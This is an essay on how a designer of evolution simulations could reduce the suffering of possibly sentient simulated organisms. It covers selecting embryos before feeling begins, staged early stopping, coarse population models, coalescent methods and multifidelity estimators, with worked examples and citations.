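An organism that can't feel yet can't be hungry or afraid. In the example run, no organism can feel during the first 200 of its 1,000 steps. A designer could stop each one at step 150, score what has developed by then, and breed from the genomes with the best scores. Embryos can't reproduce in nature, but a program can breed from their genomes alone, so no organism would have to live past step 150.

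By step 150, a simulated animal might have a skeleton, eyes and most of its brain's wiring. The program could measure its legs, calculate how sharp an image its eyes would form, or check whether it bends away from a touch. Stopping the animal's simulation then would cause no suffering if it could not yet feel, though some philosophers would count the loss of its future as a harm. These early tests would also have to predict how well the animal would have done as an adult.

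### When might feeling begin?

Lawmakers have faced a similar question about laboratory animals. The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) protects live cephalopods, such as octopuses, and live non-human vertebrates, including larvae that feed independently and mammalian foetuses in the last third of their normal development. The stated reason for including foetuses at this stage is their higher risk of pain and distress, which may also harm their later development. The directive gives no reason for including the larvae, but an animal that finds its own food has to sense its surroundings and act on them, and an inspector can easily see whether it is feeding.

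If a simulated animal took 300 steps to develop, the last third of its development would begin at step 200. The directive also covers animals at earlier stages if they will live past that point and the procedure is likely to make them suffer later. This would matter to a designer who stops most embryos but lets the best tenth grow up, because a test that damages an embryo's leg at step 100 may cause pain at step 300, even if the embryo felt nothing at the time.

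Experts disagreed about the evidence for such limits. EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, recommended protecting foetuses in the last third of gestation. According to *Newcastle consensus meeting on carbon dioxide euthanasia of laboratory animals*, the Royal Society complained in an open letter that EFSA's report, which also covered invertebrates and methods of killing, sometimes failed to use objective scientific data. The European Parliament (2009) wanted the law to cover vertebrate embryos and foetuses where there was evidence of a risk, but the final text names only mammalian foetuses.

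Germany has already changed a limit of this kind. It banned the killing of newly hatched male chicks, which are of little use to egg producers, so hatcheries can determine the sex of embryos in the egg and destroy the males. The law originally allowed this only up to day 7 of the 21-day incubation. Zootecnica International's *Comprehensive study concludes chicken embryo pain perception starts on day 13th* reports that the government changed the limit to day 13 in response to new research. The German Animal Welfare Federation objected that the government relied on a single study. A review, *Ban of day old chick culling*, describes the onset of pain perception in chick embryos as still unknown.

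The onset of sentience probably also differs between species. Animal Ethics' *The development of sentience in juvenile animals* (2021) explains that animals that can get around soon after birth are likely to become sentient earlier than those born helpless, though there are exceptions. Embryos in eggs tend to be more active than those in wombs. Low oxygen and substances such as adenosine keep lambs mostly inactive in the womb, for example. Zebrafish start hunting a couple of days after hatching, when they have about 100,000 neurons compared with an adult's 10 million. Young zebrafish can stay less active for days after a harmful stimulus, which is better evidence of feeling than a reflex would be. But all such evidence is indirect, because no one can measure consciousness directly.

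A fixed step limit would therefore work poorly for a simulation whose species develop at different speeds. The designer could instead choose a stage of development, such as the first time something an animal senses changes its later behavior. An even more cautious designer could let the brain's wiring grow without ever running the brain, but real brains need activity to develop properly, so the embryos would be less realistic. Stopping at step 150 is a compromise that leaves a margin of 50 steps in case feeling begins earlier than estimated.

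### How much slower is evolution?

Breeders often select on one trait to improve another, and they call the resulting change in the second trait a correlated response. For organisms that the program copies from one parent, the formula is

CR / R = r × √(H²ₑ / H²ₐ)

CR is the gain in adult fitness per generation when the program selects on an early trait, and R is the gain when it selects equally strictly on adult fitness. H²ₑ and H²ₐ are the heritabilities of the early trait and adult fitness. The genetic correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the genetic effects on the two vary together.

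The formula follows from the breeder's equation. With a selection intensity of i, selecting on the early trait raises its genetic value by i√H²ₑ standard deviations and that of adult fitness by r times as much. Selecting directly on adult fitness raises its genetic value by i√H²ₐ standard deviations. Dividing the first gain in adult fitness by the second gives the formula.

The genetic correlation can differ from the correlation a researcher would observe in the animals. An embryo in a warm nest may be large at step 150 and grow into a healthy adult, but its offspring won't inherit the nest.

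Suppose the genetic correlation is 0.5 and the heritabilities are equal. Adult fitness then improves half as fast, so the simulation needs 2,000 generations instead of 1,000. With 1,000 organisms per generation and 150 steps each, that is 300 million life-steps. The organisms feel none of these if the onset of feeling stays at step 200, but they could feel up to 800 million of the original billion. The table shows the results for other correlations and the effect of a mistake about the onset.

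| Genetic correlation | Generations needed | Total life-steps | Felt life-steps if onset is really at step 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1,250 | 188 million | 38 million |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 300 million | 60 million |
| 0.3 | 3,333 | 500 million | 100 million |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 1.5 billion | 300 million |

If feeling begins at step 120, the original run could have had up to 880 million felt life-steps. Judging organisms early would reduce that maximum even with a correlation of 0.1, but at that correlation it would take more computing than the original run.

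Selecting organisms early can improve adult fitness as fast as selecting adults directly. Luck over a lifetime affects an adult's fitness, so fitness may be much less heritable than the shape of an embryo. If the heritabilities are 0.8 for the early trait and 0.2 for adult fitness, the square root of their ratio is 2, so a genetic correlation of 0.5 between the two is enough for equally strict early selection to match direct selection. The designer could also speed up early selection with a stricter cut-off, though this would use up genetic variation faster. But if the correlation is negative, early selection makes adults less fit, and a stricter cut-off makes this worse.

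### How well do early measures predict later ones?

Nobody can know the correlation for organisms that don't exist yet, but livestock breeders already make early predictions. They use an animal's DNA to estimate its genetic value before it has grown up. *The Breeder's Equation and Selection Response*, a textbook chapter, gives an example about the weaning weight of beef cattle that assumes an accuracy (the correlation between estimated and true genetic value) of 0.60. With five years between generations, the gain is 2.8 kilograms a year. But breeders base these estimates on animals whose later performance they have recorded, much as a surrogate model needs training on full lives.

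Judging a newborn brain is more like judging an artificial neural network before training. In neural architecture search, a program looks for the best way to wire a network. Training every candidate is expensive, so researchers have devised scores that they can calculate from an untrained network by passing data through it once or a few times. *InTrain* (2026) reports a rank correlation of about 0.86 between its score and accuracy after training, for one standard collection of networks. (A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.)

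A score that works well on one collection of networks may do poorly on another. *CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 methods on four collections of image-processing networks. A score called NASWOT had a correlation of 0.759 with final accuracy in one collection and 0.309 in another. Counting each network's adjustable parameters gave 0.724 and 0.397. The paper concludes that no single score robustly beats this count, although in its own results a score called ZiCo beat it in all four collections, by very little in one of them. Combining five measures of the untrained networks gave correlations between 0.66 and 0.93. Briefly training a sample of the networks, which took about 1 per cent of the computation needed to train them all fully, raised this range to between 0.72 and 0.95.

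Results were very different for networks that process language. The best score from untrained networks had a correlation of only 0.31, but results after eight passes through the training data had a correlation of about 0.92. This is a problem for judging organisms early, because learning is one of the things that might make them suffer. If organisms are like these language networks, the most useful evidence about them appears only after they have started to learn, when they may already be able to feel.

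A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked candidate is good. In the collection where networks differed only in size, the improved ranking had a correlation of 0.894, but in one test the network ranked first reached an accuracy of only 67.6 per cent, when over 70 per cent was possible. A single misleading training curve caused the mistake. Breeding from the 100 top-ranked embryos would be less risky than breeding from only the first.

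### Stopping in stages

A designer who can't predict enough from embryos could let only the promising ones continue. Engineers do this with successive halving, which runs all the candidates briefly, discards the worse half, runs the rest for longer, and repeats. *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes* (Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on networks that predict clicks on advertisements, with 256 candidates at a time. The method found the best candidate in all 100 trials when it kept at least 32 finalists. With fewer, it could discard candidates that started slowly but would have won. The paper also tested predicting each candidate's later progress, but this required some complete runs as training data, and keeping more finalists was a better use of the same computing power.

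The designer could keep the same proportion of organisms, one in eight. If the program discarded half of each generation at step 150, half of the remainder at step 300 and half again at step 600, 125 of every 1,000 organisms would reach step 1,000. A generation would have at most 175,000 felt life-steps instead of 800,000, a reduction of 78 per cent. The program would still judge the remaining organisms as adults, so it could select for some behaviour that embryos don't show.

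Successive halving works less well when candidates often overtake one another. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) studied learning curves, which show how a machine-learning method's error rate changes as it receives more data. In about 14 per cent of the curves, the method significantly worsened at some point or broke the usual pattern of diminishing returns. The proportion was 1.5 per cent for decision trees and 58 per cent for one type of support vector machine. Successive halving almost always picked the best or second-best of five methods whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less often in a group whose curves crossed frequently. Early judgement may therefore be more reliable for comparing animals that develop in similar ways than for comparing animals that develop differently, such as a grasshopper and a caterpillar.

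A designer who doesn't know how early the program can safely judge organisms could hedge by using Hyperband. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that this method runs several versions of successive halving in parallel. Some start with many candidates and discard most of them early, while others start with fewer and run each one longer. In a simulation of evolution, the slower versions would protect organisms that develop late, but they would also contain more organisms that might feel.

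Engineers have used early stopping in evolutionary searches too. In *Generalized Early Stopping in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, Arza, Le Goff and Hart (2023) evolved controllers for games, robots and classic control problems. Their program compared each candidate's score over time with that of the best candidate so far, and stopped the test if the candidate fell too far behind. Every candidate first got a grace period to allow for a slow start. Stopping early saved up to 75 per cent of the computing time, but like all such methods it assumes that candidates that do badly at first usually do badly in the end.

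Sometimes the program can stop a test early without changing the result. Arza and colleagues describe a method by Bongard that stops a robot's test once the robot can no longer beat the current best. Suppose an animal needs 100 units of food by step 300 to breed, and can find at most one unit per step. If it has 15 units at step 220, it will have at most 95 by step 300, so the program can stop simulating it without affecting which animals breed. European law similarly requires researchers who use laboratory animals to replace death with earlier, humane end-points as far as possible. But by step 220 the simulated animal has already been able to feel for 20 steps, and it may have been hungry for all of them.

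### What embryos don't show

An embryo can't show whether it will feed its young, remember where it buried food or work with others to drive off a predator. Its brain's wiring might give some clues, but many of these skills develop through learning and contact with others. A program that judges only embryos would select for such skills only if they happened to correlate with something it could measure at step 150.

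Selection would not act on genes that have no effect before step 150. A mutation that makes adults infertile at step 400 could spread by chance, because the program copies genomes from embryos and doesn't require fertile adults. Biologists have proposed a milder version of this process to explain ageing, since few wild animals live long enough for selection to remove genes that harm only the old. After 2,000 generations of selection on embryos alone, the genomes might produce excellent embryos that could not survive as adults.

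Selection would also favour animals that develop quickly. Animal Ethics notes that a wildebeest can stand within six minutes of birth, while humans are born helpless. A score based on movement at that age would rank the wildebeest far above the human. Within a species, animals that rushed their development could score well even if they grew weaker bones or smaller brains. An animal that needed a long childhood to become intelligent would probably lose to them.

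### The correlation and the onset can change

The figure of 2,000 generations is based on a constant genetic correlation of 0.5, but selection tends to reduce the correlation. Mutations that improve both the embryo and the adult spread quickly, and once every organism has them, they no longer contribute to the differences between organisms. More of the remaining differences then come from genes that help the embryo but harm the adult. New mutations may restore some of the correlation, so it is hard to predict how fast it will fall.

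If it halves every 500 generations, adults will gain only as much in 2,000 generations as direct selection would achieve in about 340. Even if the simulation ran forever, adults would never gain more than direct selection would achieve in 361 generations. The embryos' scores would keep improving, so these scores alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

To detect when early traits stop predicting adult fitness, the designer would have to let some organisms grow up. Running 100 full lives every 100 generations would add 2,000 lives to the simulation and at most 1.6 million felt life-steps, 0.2 per cent of the original maximum. The designer could then replace those traits. These checks would also reveal harmful genes that act late, but removing them would require selecting on adults or on a predictor of the harm.

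The onset of feeling could also change. An embryo that can already sense and respond to its surroundings may score better than one that can't, so selection could make the ability to feel appear earlier. If the onset moved one step earlier every ten generations, it would reach step 150 after 500 generations. If nobody noticed, a run of 2,000 generations would include about 112 million felt life-steps.

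The program therefore has to keep checking embryos for signs of sentience, such as loops in the brain or the first learning signals, which it can do without injuring them. It could also stop each embryo as soon as a sign appeared. Embryos that developed the sign early would then have less time to earn points, which would counteract the pressure towards an earlier onset. But an embryo that could feel without showing the sign would get more time, so selection might favour embryos that the check misses. Using several independent signs would make the check harder to evade.

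### Which studies could use embryos?

Judging organisms before they can feel is best suited to research on how bodies develop. A researcher could study how changes in growth turn a leg into a flipper, since the limb's structures may form before the animal can feel. The simulation would show how the genome can produce a flipper, but not why animals with flippers had more offspring. An engineer could also judge organisms this early to find a good skeleton for a robot.

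Estimates of how often something evolves would be much less reliable. The program could count the worlds in which embryos develop good eyes, but the count would depend on how much fitness the designer assigned to eyes that the animal never uses. In a study of whale history, embryos could help explain how the hind legs disappeared, but like a surrogate model, they would leave no record of how the ancestors lived.

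Researchers studying feeling would have to stop just before feeling appears. They could still trace how the nerves that detect injury evolve, because these can exist without any experience of pain.

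## Can the lives nobody studies be simulated coarsely?

Research on how animals hunt, migrate or raise young needs some animals that reach adulthood, but perhaps not many. A researcher who wants to know how wolves came to hunt in packs has to simulate wolves in detail and give them something to hunt, but the mice, beetles and earthworms in the same forest may matter only through their numbers. The program could simulate these coarsely, with a model that takes less computation and tracks groups, averages or simplified individuals instead of detailed lives. If nothing in the coarse model can feel, the animals it covers add no suffering.

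### How much detail is enough?

The best-known argument for leaving out detail concerns simulated people. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Bostrom argued that an advanced civilisation could have enough computing power to simulate its ancestors because it wouldn't have to simulate the whole universe, only enough to keep the simulated people from noticing anything odd. It could omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in a compressed form, and work out what a microscope shows only when somebody looks through one. He estimated that simulating every human mind in history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations.

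Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) point out in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* that computer games already save computation by drawing only the walls that the player can see. They expect simulations that need little computing to greatly outnumber those that need a lot. If consciousness takes a lot of computing and has no practical use, most simulated people might therefore not be conscious, though they allow that consciousness could also be a side effect of computation.

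A designer can't assume that a coarse simulation contains no feeling. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, notes that large-scale suffering can't arise in a simulation that clearly lacks consciousness, but many simulations may not be clear cases. An equation for the number of mice clearly lacks consciousness, but a simplified mouse with a small working brain is not a clear case. If simulated societies with conscious minds become feasible, Saad thinks there is about a 40 per cent chance that people will run them on a large scale without believing that they contain such minds.

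Bostrom's standard is also too lenient for a simulation of evolution, because selection acts on differences that no organism notices. A deer never sees the worms in its gut, but they affect how many fawns it has. Even a small mismatch between the coarse and detailed parts of a world can mislead the researcher. Suppose dense woodland is simulated coarsely, and deer there leave 5 per cent more offspring because the coarse model slightly underestimates hunger. A gene that keeps its carriers in dense woodland would spread. If 1 per cent of the deer had it at first, and deer without it always stayed in the detailed part, about 57 per cent would have it after 100 generations. The researcher might conclude that deer had evolved a preference for dense woodland.

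How much detail a designer can leave out depends on what the simulation is meant to study. In *Welfare Biology and AI*, an essay on how a superintelligent AI might affect animals, Drescher (2026) writes that an AI studying what values a civilisation develops can simulate a few thousand people and their forerunners in detail and the surrounding animals coarsely, so that most of the animals have no experiences. She thinks that statistical shortcuts would defeat the purpose if the AI is studying the evolutionary dynamics themselves, such as how interactions between nervous systems lead to cooperation or tool use.

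She estimates that, in the second case, one replay of the last 500 million years would take about 10⁴⁸ operations and contain about 10³⁸ organism-seconds of potential experience. These are one author's rough figures, which she presents as the high end of the range. Simulating molecules as well as neurons would take about 10⁵⁷ operations but add no organisms, so the amount of computing a simulation needs doesn't reliably indicate how much suffering it could contain.

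Drescher probably draws the line between her two cases too sharply. Her example of a run that needs a lot of compute is meant to show what range of civilisations can emerge, which is close to the purpose of her example that needs little. Many research questions also fall between the two cases. Someone studying the evolution of tool use needs to simulate the nervous systems of the animals that might use tools, and perhaps those of the termites they fish for, but might need only a count of nematodes. Most of the organisms in Drescher's estimate are nematodes and arthropods, so simulating even some of these groups coarsely could remove a large part of the total.

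A simulation can also leave lives out by starting late. In *The real advantages of the simulation solution to the problem of natural evil*, Crummett (2020) considers whether the programmers of a simulated world might be to blame for the suffering in nature. He suggests in a note that they may have skipped the ages before life began. This would save computing but prevent no suffering, since nothing was alive. A designer could prevent a great deal of suffering by starting after most of animal history, for example by giving the first organisms genomes copied from real animals. The simulation would not repeat the evolution that produced those genomes, or whatever suffering it involved, so it would show nothing about how they evolved.

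### Groups, averages and switching

A population of young fish can number in the billions, far too many for a program to track individually. In *Super-individuals a simple solution for modelling large populations on an individual basis* (1995), Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed giving each simulated individual an extra number for how many real individuals it represents. One record might represent 5,000 young herring of the same age and weight in the same place. If a tenth of them die, the program changes the number to 4,500. If half of the shoal drifts into colder water, the program splits the record in two.

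Super-individuals work well for herring that are nearly identical, but evolution keeps producing individuals that differ. If one newborn in 100 has a new mutation, a population of 1,000 needs about ten new records per generation. Most of these lineages soon die out, and the program can merge records that differ only slightly. But merging removes some of the variation that selection acts on.

A super-individual can also have a detailed brain. The program would then simulate one herring's life and count the result 5,000 times. If that life includes 800 steps after sentience onset, the program simulates 800 felt life-steps instead of four million. When a cod eats one of the 5,000, the program only subtracts one from the count, so no herring has to experience the death. But all 5,000 would make the same choices, so this version would be useless for studying how herring learn from different experiences.

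An equation can go further and do without individuals. A common one for the size of a population is

change in N = rN(1 − N/K)

where N is the number of animals, r is the rate at which they would multiply with unlimited food, and K is the number the land can support. With 400 mice, an r of 0.5 per season and room for 1,000, the change is 0.5 × 400 × 0.6, or 120 more mice. If the researcher only needs to know how many mice the foxes can eat, this may be enough.

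But averages leave out differences between animals. Suppose a mouse needs 60 units of food to breed, and half of the mice find 180 while the other half find 20. The average is 100, so a model that uses only the average lets every mouse breed, even though half of them found too little food. A species represented by a single average also can't evolve by selection, because it has no variation.

The program can fix part of this by storing the spread of each trait along with its average. If the mice that breed average 2 grams heavier than the whole population and the heritability is 0.4, the program can use the breeder's equation to raise the average weight by 0.8 grams per generation. Background mice could then get bigger as their predators changed. But they could evolve only in the traits the designer had listed, so they would never evolve an unexpected defence.

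The program can also switch an animal between levels of detail. A deer might be a row in a table, with an age, a weight and a position, until a wolf under study comes close. The program would then give the deer a full body and brain, and turn it back into a row after the wolf left. If the deer were simulated in full for only 50 of the 800 steps after onset, its possible experience would fall by 94 per cent. Its fear might fall by much less, because those 50 steps are the ones it spends near a wolf.

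### Tracing only the ancestors

Some genetic simulations can leave out nearly every organism and still get the right answer. Geneticists often want to know what pattern of genetic differences to expect in a sample from a population. They could simulate the population forwards for thousands of generations, but most of the organisms in such a run leave no descendants in the sample. Coalescent simulation, based on mathematics John Kingman published in 1982, starts from the sample and works backwards through its ancestors.

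Suppose every generation has 1,000 diploid organisms, each with two copies of every gene, so there are 2,000 copies of any one gene. A geneticist samples ten of today's copies of one gene. Each descends from one copy in the previous generation, and any two have a 1 in 2,000 chance of sharing a parent copy. When they do, their lineages merge. Ten lineages form 45 pairs, so the first merger takes about 44 generations on average. The last two lineages form only one pair, so their merger takes about 2,000 generations on average.

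For a population of N organisms and a sample of n copies, the expected number of generations back to the common ancestor is

T = 4N(1 − 1/n)

and the expected total length of all the branches in the family tree is

L = 4N(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1))

With N = 1,000 and n = 10, T is 3,600 generations and L is about 11,300 lineage-generations (one lineage followed for one generation). A forward run over the same 3,600 generations would contain 3.6 million organisms.

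| Gene copies sampled | Generations to common ancestor | Lineage-generations in the tree | Organisms in a forward run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2.0 million |
| 10 | 3,600 | 11,300 | 3.6 million |
| 100 | 3,960 | 20,700 | 4.0 million |

Larger samples add little because the extra lineages soon merge with others. The program does even less work than the figure of 11,300 suggests, because it doesn't go through the generations one at a time. It draws nine random waiting times, merges a random pair of lineages after each, and then scatters mutations along the branches, without simulating any organism's life. If the 3.6 million organisms in the forward run were detailed, with up to 800 felt steps each, using the coalescent instead would avoid up to 2.9 billion felt steps.

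This works only if the gene doesn't affect reproduction. The program can then draw the family tree first and add the mutations afterwards, because the mutations don't affect which lineages survive. With selection, the shape of the tree depends on which organisms had which mutations. Geneticists have extended the method to some simple cases, such as a single favourable gene spreading through a population, but a trait like pack hunting depends on many genes and on how other animals behave.

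The calculation also assumes that the stretch of DNA has never recombined. With recombination, one end of a chromosome may come from an animal's grandmother and the other from its grandfather, so different stretches can have different family trees. A program can handle this by following more lineages, which makes it slower, but it still doesn't have to simulate any animal's life.

The saving is therefore largest where it does the least to reduce suffering. A geneticist studying genes without effects has no reason to simulate hunger or fear, and even an ordinary forward simulation of such genes contains no brains. These studies can leave out how the ancestors lived because it doesn't affect the result, but in research on adaptation it often determines the result.

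The coalescent can still shorten a simulation that needs selection. SLiM, a program by Benjamin Haller and Philipp Messer, simulates populations forwards in time and allows for selection. Suppose selection began only 200 generations ago. SLiM can run those 200 generations and record who descended from whom. A coalescent program called msprime can then complete the family tree by tracing the remaining lineages back from the organisms that started the run until they meet. The forward part contains 200,000 organisms instead of 3.6 million. A designer of detailed organisms could use the same approach to start with a realistic variety of genes without simulating the thousands of generations that would have produced it. The result would be wrong if important selection had taken place earlier.

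### When averages give the wrong answer

Coarse models can predict the wrong outcome even for simple organisms. In *The importance of being discrete* (2000), Nadav Shnerb and colleagues studied organisms that die at a steady rate and multiply only where they meet wandering catalysts, which could represent food. When catalysts were scarce on average, an equation for average densities predicted that the organisms would die out. In simulations with separate individuals, they survived in colonies where several catalysts happened to be close together, and the colonies moved with them. In two dimensions, the organisms always survived.

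As a simplified example, suppose 100 patches hold 100 organisms each. The population doubles every generation in ten good patches and halves in the other 90. Applying the average growth factor of 0.65 to all 10,000 organisms would leave about 135 after ten generations. But if offspring stay where they are born and have enough space, the good patches alone will hold more than a million organisms by then.

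Averages can also keep alive a population that should have died out. An equation allows a third of a wolf, which can later multiply into a pack. Ecologists call this the atto-fox problem, after a model of rabies in which infected foxes fell to about a billionth of a billionth of a fox per square kilometre and then caused a second outbreak. The program can prevent this by rounding small populations to whole animals, or by simulating individuals when numbers are low.

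Which animals meet also matters. In *Evolutionary Games and Spatial Chaos* (1992), Martin Nowak and Robert May filled a grid with cooperators and defectors. Each cell played against its neighbours and then copied the highest-scoring strategy nearby. Defectors would have taken over if all players had been equally likely to meet. On the grid, cooperators survived in clusters, and for some payoffs they settled at about 32 per cent of the population.

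A researcher can't correct for this by adding some cooperation to the coarse result, because spatial structure can also reduce cooperation. Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli showed this in *Spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the snowdrift game* (2004), using a different game in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift and each would rather dig alone than stay there. The error therefore depends on what the animals gain and lose by cooperating, which may itself be evolving.

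Averages are least useful when the outcome depends on a single lineage. Richard Lenski's laboratory has been evolving twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* since 1988. Their growth medium contains citrate, which the original bacteria could not use as food when oxygen was present. No population evolved this ability for more than 30,000 generations, and then one did. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski investigated why in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli* (2008). They revived frozen bacteria from different points in that population's history and let them evolve again. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion cells descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later generations were significantly more likely to evolve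 the ability. The researchers concluded that at least one earlier mutation, present by generation 20,000, had made this possible.

A coarse model that tracked only the average growth rate would probably have left out that earlier mutation. The program also couldn't have switched the lineage to full detail in time, because the lineage didn't look important yet. This is a serious problem for estimates of how often something evolves, since rare innovations often start in such lineages.

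Lenski's team could go back to earlier bacteria because they freeze samples every 500 generations. A simulation could save its coarse populations and rerun part of the history in detail after something interesting happens. If an innovation takes 50 generations to develop in a population of 1,000, the rerun needs 50,000 detailed lives instead of a million. But this helps only if the coarse model can produce the innovation or some sign of it. Rerunning a sample of seemingly ordinary stretches in detail would show how often the coarse model misses an innovation.

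### An organism that starts in mid-life needs a past

Suppose a wolf under study meets a deer that has existed only as a row in a table. The row lists the deer's age as 600 steps, its weight as 60 kilograms and its location as the northern valley. To simulate the encounter, the program has to give the deer an adult brain. An adult deer knows where the water is, which plants are bitter and what a wolf smells like, and the program has to get this knowledge from somewhere other than the row.

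The simulator could go back and simulate the deer from birth. That would add 400 felt life-steps before the encounter, and if most deer eventually meet a wolf, little of the saving would remain. The simulator could instead copy the mind of a deer that has already been simulated in detail. If one such deer provided the minds of 1,000 others, 400 felt life-steps would replace 400,000. But all 1,000 would know the same paths and make the same mistakes, which wolves could exploit much as they would exploit a script. A statistical model trained on many deer simulated in detail could produce more varied minds.

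Such a model has to account for which deer survive. Suppose half of all deer die by step 300, and the bold ones die more often. The deer still alive at step 600 are then more cautious, on average, than the full set of newborns would have been if they had all grown up. If the program ignores this, wolves will meet prey that are too easy to catch.

The invented past also has to agree with everything else in the world. In the nineteenth-century book *Omphalos*, Philip Gosse argued that God made the world recently but with signs of age, such as growth rings in newly created trees. Crummett replies that the signs are far too consistent for this, since fossils, genetic similarities and the age of rocks all point independently to the same history. A deer's history leaves traces too, in its teeth, its scars and the memories of other deer. If a deer remembers a hard winter, it should have been in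 a valley that had one, and its mother should remember that winter too.

Bostrom suggested that the director of a simulation could repair mistakes by editing the minds that had noticed them, or by going back a few seconds and running them again. If the organisms can feel, a rerun makes them live through those seconds twice. Editing takes less computation, but a researcher who studies how animals learn can't trust memories that the program has changed.

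Invented memories can be far more extreme than a deer's memory of winter. Schwitzgebel (2024) asks the reader to consider a virtual reality that started five minutes ago and contains only the reader and their immediate surroundings. All the reader's memories from before then would be false, including those of illness and bereavement. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom mentioned what he called a far-fetched solution to the problem of evil, in which nobody has ever suffered and all memories of suffering are illusions. He added that people can take this seriously only while they aren't suffering.

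A pain that never happened adds nothing to the total suffering, but remembering it might. Suppose a deer is injured for 30 steps at a valence of −5 and later spends 20 steps recalling the injury at a valence of −1. The injury adds 150 and the recollection adds 20. If the program invents the memory instead of simulating the injury, that deer adds only 20. But if the program copies the memory into 1,000 deer, they add 20,000, as much as about 118 real injuries with their recollections. Producing the memory could also cause suffering, as filling in a lookup table could, if the program can make a realistic memory only by simulating a starving deer.

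The designer could try to leave out the painful memories and keep what the animal would have learned from them. Human memory sometimes works this way. In 1911, the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described a patient with amnesia whose hand he had pricked with a hidden pin. She later refused to shake hands with him, though she couldn't remember why. A deer could start out wary of the northern valley without remembering an attack there, but it might still feel afraid whenever it came near.

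If the program gave all the deer happy pasts with no learned wariness, they would be less fearful, and the wolves would be hunting prey that had never learned to avoid them. That might be acceptable in a study of how wolves run together. But researchers studying how fear develops over a deer's life could not use deer whose pasts the program supplied, whether happy or painful, because any fear the deer had at the start would have come from the program.

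## How few detailed lives are enough to correct a coarse simulation?

A few detailed lives can remove a coarse simulation's bias, and very few are enough if the coarse and detailed models give similar results. Simulating more organisms coarsely doesn't remove the bias. *Analytically Optimal Sample Allocations for Nested Multivariate Multifidelity Control Variate Estimators* (2026) explains that replacing an accurate model with one that needs less computation can reduce the random error of an estimate but introduces a bias.

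### The same organisms in both models

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much food deer find on average. The program draws 10,000 newborn deer at random, each with a genome, a birthplace and a list of random numbers that determines chance events, such as the weather. It runs all 10,000 in the coarse model and also runs ten of them in the detailed model. In the coarse model, all 10,000 deer average 100 units of food and those ten average 104. In the detailed model, the ten average 92.

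The coarse model therefore overestimates by about 12 units. The ten deer also seem to be luckier than most, since even the coarse model gives them 4 units more than the rest. Subtracting those 4 units from 92 gives a corrected estimate of 88. Statisticians call the coarse result a control variate, and write the estimate as

estimate = D̄ₘ + a(C̄ₙ − C̄ₘ)

where D̄ₘ is the average of the m detailed lives, C̄ₘ is the coarse average for the same m organisms, and C̄ₙ is the coarse average for all n. The example uses a weight, a, of 1.

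If the m organisms are a random sample, the bracketed term averages zero over many repetitions, however wrong the coarse model is. *Control variates with neural surrogates for uncertainty quantification in kinetic equations* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any value of a, and applies the method with a neural network as the coarse model.

The weight does affect the random error. The best choice is r times the standard deviation of the detailed results divided by that of the coarse results, where r is the correlation between the two models. The variance of the estimate is then

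V = σ²((1 − r²)/m + r²/n)

where σ² is the variance of the detailed results. Only detailed lives can reduce the first term, which comes from differences between organisms that the coarse model fails to predict. Coarse runs reduce the second.

Suppose the researcher wants a standard error (the square root of V) of one tenth of a standard deviation. With detailed lives alone, the researcher would need 100 of them, because σ²/100 is the square of σ/10. The table shows how many detailed lives the researcher needs if coarse runs are plentiful.

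| Correlation between the models | Detailed lives needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 75 |
| 0.8 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 19 |
| 0.95 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2 |

A correlation of 0.5 sounds useful but spares only a quarter of the lives, because the formula squares it.

The two models have to share their random numbers for r to be high. If a deer has a mild winter in one model and a hard one in the other, its two results will differ even if both models are accurate. Sharing random numbers can be difficult when the future depends on how long a process has already been running. *Simulation and inference methods for non-Markovian stochastic biochemical reaction networks* (2025) describes two effective ways to simulate chemical networks of this kind, but neither provides the exact pairing that these correction methods need.

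### Counting suffering instead of computing time

Engineers choose m and n to get the smallest error for a given amount of computing. Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, in *Optimal model management for multifidelity Monte Carlo estimation*, derive the best allocation. With one coarse model it is

n/m = √((c_D/c_C) × r²/(1 − r²))

where c_D and c_C are the costs of a detailed and a coarse run. If a detailed life takes 100 times as much computing as a coarse one and r is 0.95, the cheapest way to reach the researcher's target is to run 13 organisms in detail and 361 coarsely.

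A designer who wants to reduce suffering can replace the amount of computing in the formula with expected suffering, which is the probability that an organism can feel multiplied by the suffering its life would contain if it could. If the coarse organisms certainly can't feel, c_C is zero and the formula no longer gives a finite number of coarse runs. The designer should then use as few detailed lives as the target allows, which is ten, along with 3,610 coarse ones. This design takes almost three times as much computing as the engineer's but uses three fewer detailed lives.

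The designer can also combine computing and suffering into a single measure by deciding how much computing to use to prevent one unit of suffering. This requires an estimate of the probability that detailed organisms can feel. The design with ten lives is best whatever that probability is, so the designer can choose it without the estimate.

If r stays at 0.95, at least ten detailed lives are needed, however many coarse runs are added. A better coarse model could raise r to 0.99 and reduce that minimum to two, but its more realistic deer might be able to feel. Using it would still cause less expected suffering overall than using the insentient model, as long as each coarse deer's expected suffering was below about 3 per cent of a detailed deer's. At 5 per cent, even the best split between coarse and detailed runs would cause as much expected suffering as 13 detailed lives.

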